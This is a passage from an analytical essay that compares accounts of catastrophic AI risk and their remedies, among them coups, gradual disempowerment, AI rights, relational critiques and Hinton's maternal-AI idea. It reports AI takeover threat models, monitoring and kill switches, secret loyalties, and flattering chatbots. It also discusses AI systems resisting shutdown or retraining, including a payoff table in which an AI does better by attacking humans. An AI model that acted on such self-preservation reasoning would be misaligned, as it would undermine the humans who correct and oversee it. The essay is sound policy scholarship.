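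The most coercive measure of the season came from rivalry between states. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes an American rule that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Officials can use it to decide who can train large models, much as Miotti would like, but its purpose is to hold back China.

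The companies' own measures leave authority where it already was. Amodei decides when Anthropic's filters are good enough, the kind of private judgement about acceptable risk that Khlaaf and Myers West object to. OpenAI now has something close to Miotti's kill switch, a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but the company operates it. Outside scrutiny can improve such arrangements. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported that when two outside researchers began testing OpenAI's safeguards, the company had not been monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The researchers could test the safeguards only because OpenAI gave them access.

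The Accord's auditors have a similar weakness. They are due to be in place a year before Illinois's audits begin, but the Accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes their findings can withdraw. To escape the audits in Illinois, it would have to persuade the legislature to change the law or a court to strike it down.

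## What remedies follow when a catastrophe of equal size is blamed on something else?

Some writers expect AI to cause a catastrophe without any system escaping its makers' control. They blame competition, harms that build up, institutions that no longer need people, leaders who use obedient AI to seize power, a society that copes badly with shocks, or laws that give AI systems no reason to keep the peace. Their remedies differ from MIRI's, as we would expect if remedies depend on what is blamed. But the writers also disagree about facts, such as how capable AI will become and whose orders it will follow, so comparing their remedies doesn't isolate the effect of framing.

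### Competition that rewards risk

In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

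Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the crash to argue that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out deeper causes. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, such as a careless engineer's mistake or a malicious user's attack. They add a third category, structural risk, in which incentives and competition keep the danger about as high even if any one person behaves better. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

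Their most serious example is nuclear war. A country deters attack by keeping some missiles that would survive a first strike. AI could help a rival find those missiles by analysing data from satellites and other sensors. A government that feared losing them might then escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning, and an off-switch for AI would not stop the war.

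Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend regulation and legal liability within countries, which put every competitor under the same pressure. Between countries, they recommend shared norms and institutions, which are harder to create because no higher authority can impose them. Governments have to agree on what the problem is and what behavior is unacceptable, then find ways to monitor one another and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that rivals can do this. The second example is less encouraging, since the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

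Competition can make products safer. Parents pay extra for a safer child seat, so manufacturers compete to make one. The structural account is most convincing when the harm falls on outsiders, or when each rival accepts more risk just to keep up. Liability deals well with harm to outsiders, because the company has to pay for it, but no court can make two governments stop racing. The structural account also leaves out a risk that MIRI would point out, which is that a developer with no rivals, and so no reason to hurry, could still build a system it couldn't control.

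### Harms that build up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the "decisive" risk of a sudden takeover by a superintelligence with an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into homes through connected fridges and mirrors. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people riot. Because nobody trusts official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

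A superintelligence is a single source of disruption that can reach every important system, and nothing counteracts it. In the 2040 story, many sources each disrupt only part of society, and the danger comes from how they reinforce one another. For example, more surveillance leads to more resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control for decisive risks, with international monitoring like that used against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. This supports the criticism that the rogue-agent framing favours concentrated authority, because she recommends such authority only for the rogue agent. However, she wants governments to use both approaches, so centralised control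 doesn't rule out the network.

Kasirzadeh's account has two weak points. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also leaves the critical thresholds for later work, so a regulator who sees fraud, unemployment and distrust all rising can't tell whether society is close to collapse or in temporary trouble.

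The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), an early effort at measurement, gives analysts a method for judging how vulnerable and how resilient a country is to advanced AI. Its premise is that we can learn little about the harm a model will do by testing it before release, because the harm also depends on how widely people use the model and what they connect it to.

### Institutions that stop needing people

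*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes people slowly losing influence over the main systems of society, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any openly hostile AI. This could still end in an existential catastrophe, because people might be unable to win their influence back.

A government that relies on income tax and human soldiers has good reasons to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI companies come to pay most of the tax, and machines do most of the policing and fighting, those reasons weaken. A general strike would no longer threaten the government. This could happen without anyone planning it, since each ministry and company may choose the cheaper or better worker.

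*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic path to catastrophe, in which widespread use of capable AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford what they need to live. Much of the management of this risk therefore has to happen "downstream", in how society adopts AI and meets people's economic needs. Alignment would not be enough, because people could still lose their livelihoods even if a laboratory tested every model and found that each did exactly what its owner wanted.

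Kulveit and co-authors call for research and data on the problem, international coordination, comprehensive regulation, limits on how fast AI's influence grows, and ways to strengthen people's influence. The list is rather general, and part of the remedy doesn't exist yet, because it includes major changes to society based on "novel fundamental research".

People who lose their jobs can still vote for a government that taxes AI companies or slows them down. This may work if they act early, but it becomes harder if every country that restrains its AI companies falls behind its rivals. The remedies for this diagnosis therefore need international coordination almost as much as those for the structural one.

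*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both the accumulative and the gradual account, and notes that both assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption may not hold. A world with failing power grids and a divided economy may be unable to build new data centres, and companies can't sell much to customers who have no income. If AI progress stalled for these reasons, societies would have more time to repair the damage.

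### Leaders with obedient AI

A dictator depends on other people, because soldiers can refuse to shoot and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could remove this check on power. One person or a small group could then take over a country, with machines doing the work that used to need thousands of willing helpers.

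According to Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and even established democracies are at risk. The summary lists three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI loyal to that leader alone. Someone could train a secret loyalty into AI that others rely on, for example in an army's drones. A few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or plan strategy that nobody else can match.

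The remedies mostly divide up power over AI:

- AI projects should enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties.
- Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Only the audits for secret loyalties are mainly technical. Buying from several suppliers is a procurement rule, and it works for the same reason a country might avoid putting its whole army under one general.

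The coup account assumes that AI will do what the plotters want. MIRI would say that nobody knows how to build such a system, so an aspiring dictator who handed an army to a superintelligence would soon lose control of it too. That is an objection to ranking coups above AI takeovers, but preventing coups would still be useful. Plotters would have to trust their AI with weapons and could hardly invite outsiders to check it for hidden goals, so stopping them would also remove one of the easier routes to an AI takeover.

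### Resilience to a normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They favour resilience, which lets society withstand an attack or failure and recover from it, over non-proliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

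That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by its abilities. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, even if AI discovers it in an afternoon. They also want to ease such bottlenecks, and ask how regulators could make trials faster.

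Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one defence among many and call resilience the most neglected. They reason that highly capable models will probably remain widely available. If so, a defence that depends on nobody misusing a model, or on every model having the right goals, will eventually fail. Hospitals can prepare for an attack by practising with their computers switched off, and governments by stockpiling protective equipment, regardless of who trained the model behind it.

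They also observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share its chief executives' belief that AI's abilities will decide what happens to society. The executives therefore promise rapid progress, while the critics concentrate on slowing it down. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports a similar imbalance, with detailed plans for building and aligning AI but little discussion of preparing society for it.

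*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, argues that governance and alignment are urgent. It also suggests that the first essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but that wouldn't make the essay wrong. A more damaging objection is that resilience only helps people who survive the first disaster. A country can learn from a cyberattack and rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction. AI that automated research might also redesign organisations or get around them, and the bottlenecks could then disappear sooner than Kapoor and colleagues expect.

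This account fits the comparison least well because Narayanan and Kapoor blame the same catastrophe on another cause and also doubt that AI will become the kind of agent that could take over.

### Laws that leave AI with nothing to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) comes closest to MIRI's description of the danger. It imagines an AI system that can plan strategically, has goals that conflict with ours, and is powerful enough to threaten us, but it blames the law for much of the danger.

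Today an AI system is its company's property. Suppose its goals overlap 40% with the company's, and the company could replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The company will want to switch the first system off or retrain it. The system has a reason to resist, and the company and the government have a reason to act before it can. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace.

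They propose to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing time. The invented payoffs below illustrate how trade would change the decision. Each number is the AI's gain, and the same numbers apply to humans with the roles reversed.

| The AI's choice | If humans keep the peace | If humans attack |
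|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5 | 1 |
| Keep the peace without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace and trade | 7 | 0 |

Without trade, the AI does better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. With trade, it does better by keeping the peace if humans do too, since it then gets 7 instead of 5. But it should still attack if it expects humans to attack. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each side mainly needs confidence that the other will keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting AIs rights would help provide that confidence, and so would a long record of small deals.

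They also explain why simpler legal changes would fail. Threatening an AI with punishment wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off arbitrarily would burden people without benefiting them, so the AI would expect them to break the promise later. A single grand peace contract would be worthless because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Ordinary contracts are small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from them.

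Salib and Goldstein would still deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep comprehensive secrets, and they take no firm position on political rights. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it. Legislators could then forbid it from buying weapons or political influence and require it to report how it uses its computing power.

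How well this works depends on the balance of power. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side having an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better to share the resources equally. But if the AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war destroys only 1%, it can expect about 94% from fighting, which leaves very little to bargain over. The AI might still keep the peace in order to trade if it would give up less by having people do some work than by spending its own time on it. But if people and AI compete for the same scarce energy, the energy needed to keep people alive may be worth more to the AI than their work.

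Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it had nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from trading with them. MIRI expects superintelligence to be that powerful, so it could agree with their whole model and still want a ban.

Another worry is that an AI with rights could use its earnings to become too powerful to bargain with. Salib and Goldstein answer that a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack anyway, so at worst the rights would delay the conflict. Someone who expects monitoring and shutdown to usually work has no reason to accept this answer, and may see the rights as a new danger.

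### Sharing ownership, computing power and profits

Critics of the AI industry were concerned about who benefits from it well before the current arguments over superintelligence. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that the usual vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people at more and more tasks, tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. A government could respond by sharing out income, ownership or access to computing power, depending on its diagnosis of the problem.

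A tax on AI profits could pay for an income for every citizen. The case for this is clearest under gradual disempowerment, at least in the version where people lose their jobs and can't afford to live. Accumulative risk supports it too, because mass unemployment is one of the harms that weaken society. But an income doesn't give people political influence. Citizens who live on a monthly payment depend on whoever pays it, and a dictator could cut off opponents. The policy also has to become law while voters still have some power. In Kasirzadeh's story of 2040, a universal basic income falls short because of political limits and because companies resist the taxes.

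Shared ownership can provide influence as well as money if the shares carry votes, which makes it a better answer to gradual disempowerment than income alone. It could also make a coup harder, since a chief executive would have to deceive or overrule more people. But if the president controlled the votes of a public fund, a president planning a coup would have another tool.

Some kinds of shared ownership would also reduce the pressure to race. Suppose two companies compete for profits of 100 and the winner takes everything. If each company owned 40% of the other, the winner's shareholders would keep 60 and the loser's would receive 40, so winning would be worth only 20 more than losing, instead of 100. Both companies would have less reason to skip a safety test. If a public fund owned 40% of both companies instead, the winner's other shareholders would receive 60 and the loser's nothing,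 so most of the pressure would remain. Cross-ownership would therefore slow the race more, but competition authorities would like it less, because companies that own shares in each other have less reason to keep prices down.

Public computing power means data centres that universities, hospitals or inspectors can use without renting from a large AI company. It is a remedy under the coup account because it makes it harder for a few people to keep powerful AI to themselves, and under the resilience account because defenders need capable AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Under the structural account, it is risky if a public laboratory uses it to train ever larger models of its own. A government could avoid that by reserving the machines for testing, defence and research on existing models.

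These measures could also weaken the motives for building the superintelligence that MIRI fears, though they would not restrain it afterwards.

### The accounts side by side

The first row of the table comes from MIRI.

| Account | Problem | Cause | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agent | An AI system causes human extinction | It has goals nobody intended and resists correction | A worldwide ban; other writers prefer alignment or containment |
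| Structural risk | Disasters, such as nuclear war, that no one person could have prevented | Incentives and competition reward dangerous choices | Regulation, liability, shared norms and treaties |
| Accumulative risk | Society collapses for good after a shock | Smaller harms from AI reinforce one another | Monitoring in each sector, with shared data |
| Gradual disempowerment | People permanently lose their influence | Institutions replace people with AI | Regulation, coordination, limits on AI's influence and support for people's |
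| AI-enabled coup | A small group seizes power | Obedient AI replaces the helpers a coup used to need | Rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, shared access, several suppliers |
| Normal technology | Society copes badly with AI's effects | Institutions adapt slowly while capable AI spreads widely | Resilience and institutional reform, with alignment as one defence |
| Rights for AI | People and AI systems fight a destructive conflict | The law gives AI nothing to gain from peace | Contract, property and tort rights, followed by duties |

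Institutional remedies appear in all six alternatives, and technical control is never the main proposal. But the authors also hold different beliefs about AI itself. MIRI expects a machine so powerful that nobody can bargain with it, while Salib and Goldstein discuss one that still has something to fear. Davidson and his co-authors expect some AI to obey its owners, and Kapoor and his co-authors expect institutions to slow AI's effects. Each remedy makes sense given its author's beliefs, so the table could look the same even if framing had no influence on the remedies.

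Salib and Goldstein provide a slightly cleaner comparison because, like Cappelen and colleagues, they keep the hostile agent and still recommend an institutional remedy.

### Remedies that help each other and remedies that conflict

A government that can't decide between these diagnoses could start with remedies that suit several of them. An outside auditor who looks for secret loyalties might also find goals that nobody intended, since neither shows in ordinary use. Liability discourages a company from cutting corners in a race and from releasing a model it can't control. International agreements are useful against a race, a takeover and a gradual loss of influence. Backup systems for electricity and hospitals limit the damage from a cyberattack, whether a criminal or an AI system started it.

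Other remedies reduce one danger while increasing another.

| Remedy | Danger it reduces | Danger it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more obedient to whoever is in charge | AI takeover | A coup |
| Putting all advanced AI in one project, as Miotti proposes | A reckless race | A coup by whoever captures the project |
| Sharing the most capable models with several organisations | A coup | Theft, misuse and escape, because there are more places to guard |
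| Letting AI systems own property | War between people and AI | Gradual disempowerment, as wealth moves to AI |

The first of these conflicts matters most for the rogue-agent framing, because many people worried about AI takeover want AI to be obedient. Suppose a president orders a fleet of armed drones to surround the parliament. Human pilots might refuse, but drones that always obey the commander-in-chief would carry out the order, and engineers who had worked only on preventing an AI takeover would consider those drones a success. Technical control could therefore raise the risk of a seizure of power, as in the earlier invented example.

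Developers could instead train the drones to refuse illegal orders. But a drone that judges its commander's orders might judge wrongly, or might use the law as an excuse to pursue its own aims. Developers could reduce this risk by training the drones to let people switch them off even when they refuse an order. The president then couldn't use the drones to surround the parliament, and the AI wouldn't gain power by refusing.

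This solution fails if the president can have the drones retrained, so someone has to control who may change the model. The law might require approval from a court and a parliamentary committee as well as the military, and let outside auditors compare the model before and after each change. The drones would then still accept human control, but no single person could redirect them. Engineers would have to make the refusals reliable and the changes visible, and institutions would have to decide who may approve the changes.

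## What is the charge of mastery, and what would a relational remedy be?

Courts and auditors can help settle who may command an AI system, but some critics object to wanting command at all. They argue that the ideal of a mind that rules everything around it has already harmed women, colonised peoples and nature, and that people who want to control AI are extending that ideal to machines. Relational remedies fit this diagnosis.

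### How a master denies dependence

In *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993), the philosopher Val Plumwood argued that, under this ideal, a master denies that he depends on his servants. He needs them to grow his food and wash his clothes, and he couldn't be a master without someone to rule. Admitting this would weaken his claim to superiority, and his denial shapes how both sides understand themselves.

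Plumwood calls the result a dualism, in which people treat the ranking of two sides as part of what each side is by nature. This differs from distinguishing two things without ranking them, as with day and night, and from ranking two groups while expecting the ranking to change. Plumwood lists five features of dualism and a way to undo each. The parallels with AI in this table are illustrations, since her book is about gender, colonialism and nature.

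| Feature | What the master does | Possible parallel in AI | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounding | Relies on other people's work and treats it as not worth noticing | A company calls its chatbot autonomous and never mentions the people who labelled its data | Acknowledge the work and the dependence |
| Radical exclusion | Exaggerates differences and ignores what the two sides share | Writers assume that human and machine minds have nothing in common | Recognise the overlap |
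| Incorporation | Describes others by what they lack compared with him | People judge an AI only by how nearly it matches a human | Describe the other side in its own terms |
| Instrumentalism | Treats others as means to his own ends | Developers treat an AI purely as a tool, whatever interests it may have | Respect the other side's own needs and aims |
| Homogenisation | Treats everyone on the other side as alike | Writers assume that all AI systems would take the same side | Recognise the variety |

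These features can make a dualism look like a fact of nature. Plumwood cites Booker T. Washington's account of slave-owners who kept elaborately clean houses but gave slaves no means to wash. The slaves' dirtiness then seemed to prove that they were closer to animals. A developer could make a similar mistake with AI. If a company trains a model to say that it has no interests, the model's statement is poor evidence that it has none, and the same is true if a company trains a model to say that it suffers.

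Plumwood finds the same pattern in classical logic, where "not-p" covers everything in the universe outside p and so has no character of its own. She prefers relevant logic, in which the negation of a statement can describe something in its own right. The comparison helps explain what she means by incorporation, but we can't infer from a logician's choice of negation how anyone treats servants or AI.

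### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Plumwood's account fits the workers behind AI better than it fits AI itself. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, describe an industry that depends on hidden and insecure labour, and note that the workers' voices are largely absent from research about them. This treatment of workers is almost exactly what Plumwood means by backgrounding.

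The picture of humans as masters and AI as their servant is also flawed because it includes only two parties. AI usually involves at least three: the model, the company that builds it and decides how it behaves, and the customer who rents it for a few minutes. A nurse who asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's notes is hardly its master, and the hospital may have given her no choice about using it. A critic who says that "humanity" dominates AI overlooks the company's role.

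Plumwood's master also looks down on the servant, but MIRI expects a superintelligence to be so much more capable than people that they could not compete with it. And we don't know whether AI systems have needs that people could neglect.

The most serious difference is the danger. Slave-owners feared people who had every right to be free, whereas a developer may fear a system that would kill everyone in pursuit of a goal it acquired by accident in training. That danger is enough to explain a wish to control such a system.

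Plumwood's view leaves room for this fear. She rejects the choice between treating nature as our slave and treating it as our master, and she doesn't assume we will never be in conflict with it. Someone could accept her whole analysis and still want a shutdown switch. They would also ask whose work the switch's owner relies on, and whether those people have a say in how the owner uses the switch.

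### Robot uprisings as slave revolts

In *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter of the book *AI Narratives*, Kanta Dihal compares robot uprisings in fiction with historical slave revolts. She argues that people who lived in ease in the past did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Machines that do only physical work raise few moral questions about how we treat them, but intelligent machines might be justified in breaking free, as human slaves were.

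This changes all four of Entman's functions while the events stay the same. In the rogue-agent framing, robots rebel because they have the wrong goals, so people need better control. In the slave-revolt version, they rebel because people enslaved them. The owners are to blame, and the remedy is to free the robots. Tighter control would only give them more reason to rebel.

Jo Walton's Thessaly novels, one of Dihal's examples, explore a peaceful remedy. The goddess Athena founds a city modeled on Plato's *Republic* and brings in robots to do the heavy labor. Socrates discovers that some of the robots can think, and the citizens have to work out what they owe these robots.

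We can't learn from fiction which version would be true of a real AI system, because writers give their robots whatever feelings suit the plot. Russell's coffee-fetching robot would resist shutdown without suffering, and freeing it would not right any wrong. The slave-revolt version would be true only of a system with interests that people are violating.

People may also be the main victims of an obedient machine. Resenha Crítica's review of *AI Narratives* quotes E. R. Truitt's chapter, which finds that people in the Latin Middle Ages already imagined artificial servants that would spy on and police populations for the powerful. The more obvious remedy for that would be to limit the servant's owner rather than free the servant.

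### Carlsmith on the wish for control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about the wish for control, but unlike many critics of mastery, he takes the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. His essay series "Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI" (2024) asks how agents with different values should relate to one another. He wrote it partly in response to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he is sympathetic to many of Yudkowsky's views.

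In a lecture at Stanford that October, Carlsmith reconstructed how those views can lead someone to want control over everything:

1. Nothing guarantees that the universe will turn out well if people leave it alone.
2. Intelligent agents do not come to share the same values as they get smarter. A chess program that improves at chess won't start to care about the poor.
3. Two sets of values that agree about everyday choices may recommend very different worlds once someone has the power to rearrange everything.
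4. The future will therefore be good, by my standards, only if agents with my values are in charge of it.

Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't specific to AI. A superintelligent version of your mother would have slightly different values from yours, so the argument seems to give you a reason to seize power before she does. Writers on AI risk tend to avoid this conclusion by treating humanity as a single team. Carlsmith thinks humans may have enough in common to justify this, but he hasn't yet heard an argument that shows they do.

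Carlsmith draws on ethics that people already practise. An AI that kills everyone to make paperclips does wrong by killing, stealing and overthrowing governments, and those acts would still be wrong if it wanted to fill the universe with happy people. If my neighbour has a hobby I consider worthless, I have no right to rearrange his garden, although I may stop him from torturing someone there. We also distinguish between changing someone's values by rational debate and by brainwashing. He thinks developers should acknowledge that some of what they do to train AI would be unacceptable if they did it to people.

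Carlsmith still takes the danger seriously, because a claim can be true even if people could use it to justify frightening behaviour. He tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears and was eaten by one. Similarly, an AI system might deserve our respect and still kill us. Carlsmith also told the students that AI risk is ultimately a technical problem, although he had written a whole series about its philosophy.

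Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, considers Robin Hanson's charge that people who worry about AI are giving in to a general fear of difference. Carlsmith replies that some differences deserve fear. If Bob likes to murder, for example, you can reasonably try to control him. Hanson expects AI systems to resemble us because developers will train them to fit into the human economy. Carlsmith thinks this conclusion is too hasty, and doubts that laws would still protect people if AI systems held most of the hard power. But he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about deciding what future minds will value.

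One reader's comment on the essay makes a point similar to Plumwood's about homogenisation. The reader argues that clever people don't unite to overpower everyone else, and that AI systems may have no more reason to unite against humans. An AI planning a takeover would then risk exposure whenever it tried to recruit another, and developers could train some systems to catch others in deception. Here a point about relations supports a technical remedy, having AI systems monitor one another. Another reader replied that the argument depends on many of the systems being reliably aligned.

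### Who takes part, who gets paid and who can refuse

DAIR, the research institute Timnit Gebru founded after she lost her job at Google, has put relational ideas into practice. Its *Towards truly community-centered research* sets out seven principles as lists of questions, including how DAIR pays the people it works with, how they can shape the research, and who can hold the researchers to account. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote an earlier statement in which DAIR called for community collaborators to take part at every stage, from first idea to publication, and described their participation as labour that deserves pay. DAIR also supports a right to refuse harmful systems, even when engineers could build them.

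Suppose a government wants AI to choose which disability claims its staff should investigate. Under DAIR's approach, claimants would help define the problem before any engineer picked a model. The government would pay them as it pays its other consultants, and it would agree in advance that they could reject the project. An outsider could check whether the claimants changed the design, how much of the budget reached them, and whether officials overrode them when they rejected the project.

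The Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR supports, applies this approach to the people who label data and moderate content. Milagros Miceli, who leads the project, insisted on paying them as researchers rather than as participants. Her earlier work had frustrated her because documenting workers' struggles did not improve their conditions. That suggests judging the project by whether workers' pay and conditions improve, which is a demanding test.

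Melissa Densmore and colleagues at the University of Cape Town warn that payment can also reduce research to a transaction, make communities dependent on researchers, and hide the difference in power between them. They propose "relational compensation", which they describe as a form of restorative justice. They still want researchers to compensate people, but don't think payment covers everything researchers owe.

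Some of DAIR's proposals are distributive as well as relational. In a statement on its second anniversary, DAIR supported small models for specific tasks and argued that the profits from technology for a language should go mainly to the people who speak it.

### Care and kinship

The political theorist Joan Tronto gives a more general account of what good relations involve. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she divides care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the recipient responds. Her later book *Caring Democracy* (2013) adds "caring with", in which citizens share the work of care fairly.

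A hospital could use these phases when it installs an AI system that predicts which patients will get worse. Nurses would say where they need help, a named manager would take responsibility for the system, and engineers would work with the nurses to keep it accurate. Patients would then report whether it had improved their care. The hospital could easily skip this last phase, since it can measure faster response times without talking to patients. Evidence of success would include changes the hospital made because patients or nurses complained.

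Care isn't automatically good. If a company's staff cared deeply about building superintelligence first, their care would not be a remedy. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) points out that members of a drug cartel care about their operation just as much as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its own, and concludes that caring responsibly includes examining the ethics of what we care about.

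*Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an essay by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, extends relations to the machines themselves. They draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota traditions in which people can have kin who aren't human, and ask how AI might become kin instead of serving as a tool or slave. They do not claim to speak for all Indigenous peoples.

A relational remedy is harder to turn into a policy. One version would require a company to get a community's consent before it mined the community's land for metals used in computers or trained a model on its language. The agreement would list what the company owed in return, and the community could withdraw if the company failed to deliver. We could judge the policy by whether companies kept their promises and whether communities that withdrew got their data back.

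It is much less clear how we would know that an AI system had become kin. The idea might encourage developers to treat their systems with more restraint, but a company could also use it to sell a chatbot as a member of the family. Kinship also doesn't guarantee safety, because people sometimes kill their relatives.

### Hinton's AI mothers

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts", so that it cares about people as a mother cares about her child (Rogelberg, 2025). He expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he doesn't think people can dominate one that is smarter than they are. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

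Hinton later told Zhao (2025) that technology company leaders would probably resist this idea because it casts people as the babies. He also argued that an AI with deep maternal instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, since most mothers would not choose to turn off those instincts. He doesn't know how to build such a system, but thinks researchers must try.

Hinton starts from the rogue-agent framing but proposes a relation of care, so the framing doesn't force people to recommend domination. But engineers would create this relation by shaping what the AI wants, which is technical control. Anyone coding proposals by type of remedy should therefore record this one as both relational and technical control.

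*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to turn the idea into a learning method. It treats care as a boundary that the AI must never find worth crossing, however valuable its own goals become. Comparing two simple designs shows why this matters. Let R be the reward an action brings the AI and H the harm it does to people.

| Design | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Care as a cost | Chooses the action with the highest R − λH |
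| Care as a boundary | Chooses the action with the highest R among those where H is no greater than a fixed limit |

Under the first design, λ sets how much reward it takes to outweigh each unit of harm. If λ is 100, the AI won't do one unit of harm for a reward of 50, but it will for a reward of 1,000. Raising λ only raises the reward required. Under the second design, no reward can justify harm above the limit. However, the AI still has to predict harm correctly, and somebody has to set the limit. A limit of zero might stop the AI from doing anything useful, because nearly every action carries some risk.

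A laboratory that adopted Hinton's proposal could test whether a model protects people even when doing so is against its own interests, for example by helping engineers replace it with a safer one. The laboratory would also have to study the people who use the model. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* discusses the worry that a powerful AI might spoil us and make us passive. Even if nobody had died, the proposal would have failed if people who used the system for five years could do less for themselves and had stopped questioning its advice.

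Feminist critics and others object to the proposal for several reasons.

Futurism's *Mommy Issues* draws on the writer Chelsea Conaboy's argument that "maternal instinct" is a modern idea created by men. If no such instinct exists, engineers can't copy it. Hinton acknowledged that mothers also face social pressure to care for their children, so his proposal doesn't rest entirely on instinct. But relying on social pressure makes the engineering harder, because a superintelligence might have no peers whose disapproval matters to it.

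Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, attributes this view to privileged men and asks for governance and accountability instead of maternal instincts. She thinks the divide is more about power than gender, since women in the same few companies could still build systems that serve the people who pay for them. She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on human chemistry and physiology. His argument is a weak objection to building protective AI, because engineers don't need to reproduce a mother's hormones if they can get reliable protective behaviour another way. But it does give us a reason to doubt Hinton's claim that the AI would keep its instincts when it could rewrite itself, since Hinton bases that claim on how human mothers feel.

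The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thinks Hinton has framed the problem wrongly. According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton's comparison puts humans in the position of babies, who have little of either and can't dismiss their mothers.

Plumwood, writing three decades earlier, also warns against reversing a hierarchy while leaving its structure in place. Hinton's proposal comes close to doing this by making the AI the parent and humanity the child. Hinton could answer that the hierarchy is unavoidable once AI becomes more intelligent than we are. That assumes someone will build such an AI, which DAIR and MIRI would both dispute, for very different reasons.

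She also distinguishes between nurturance as helping others to grow and nurturance as a subordinate's sensitivity to the moods of someone powerful. A chatbot that flatters its users offers only the second kind. Developers who reward a model whenever users approve of its answers could easily produce flattery and mistake it for care.

### Can good relations restrain a hostile system?

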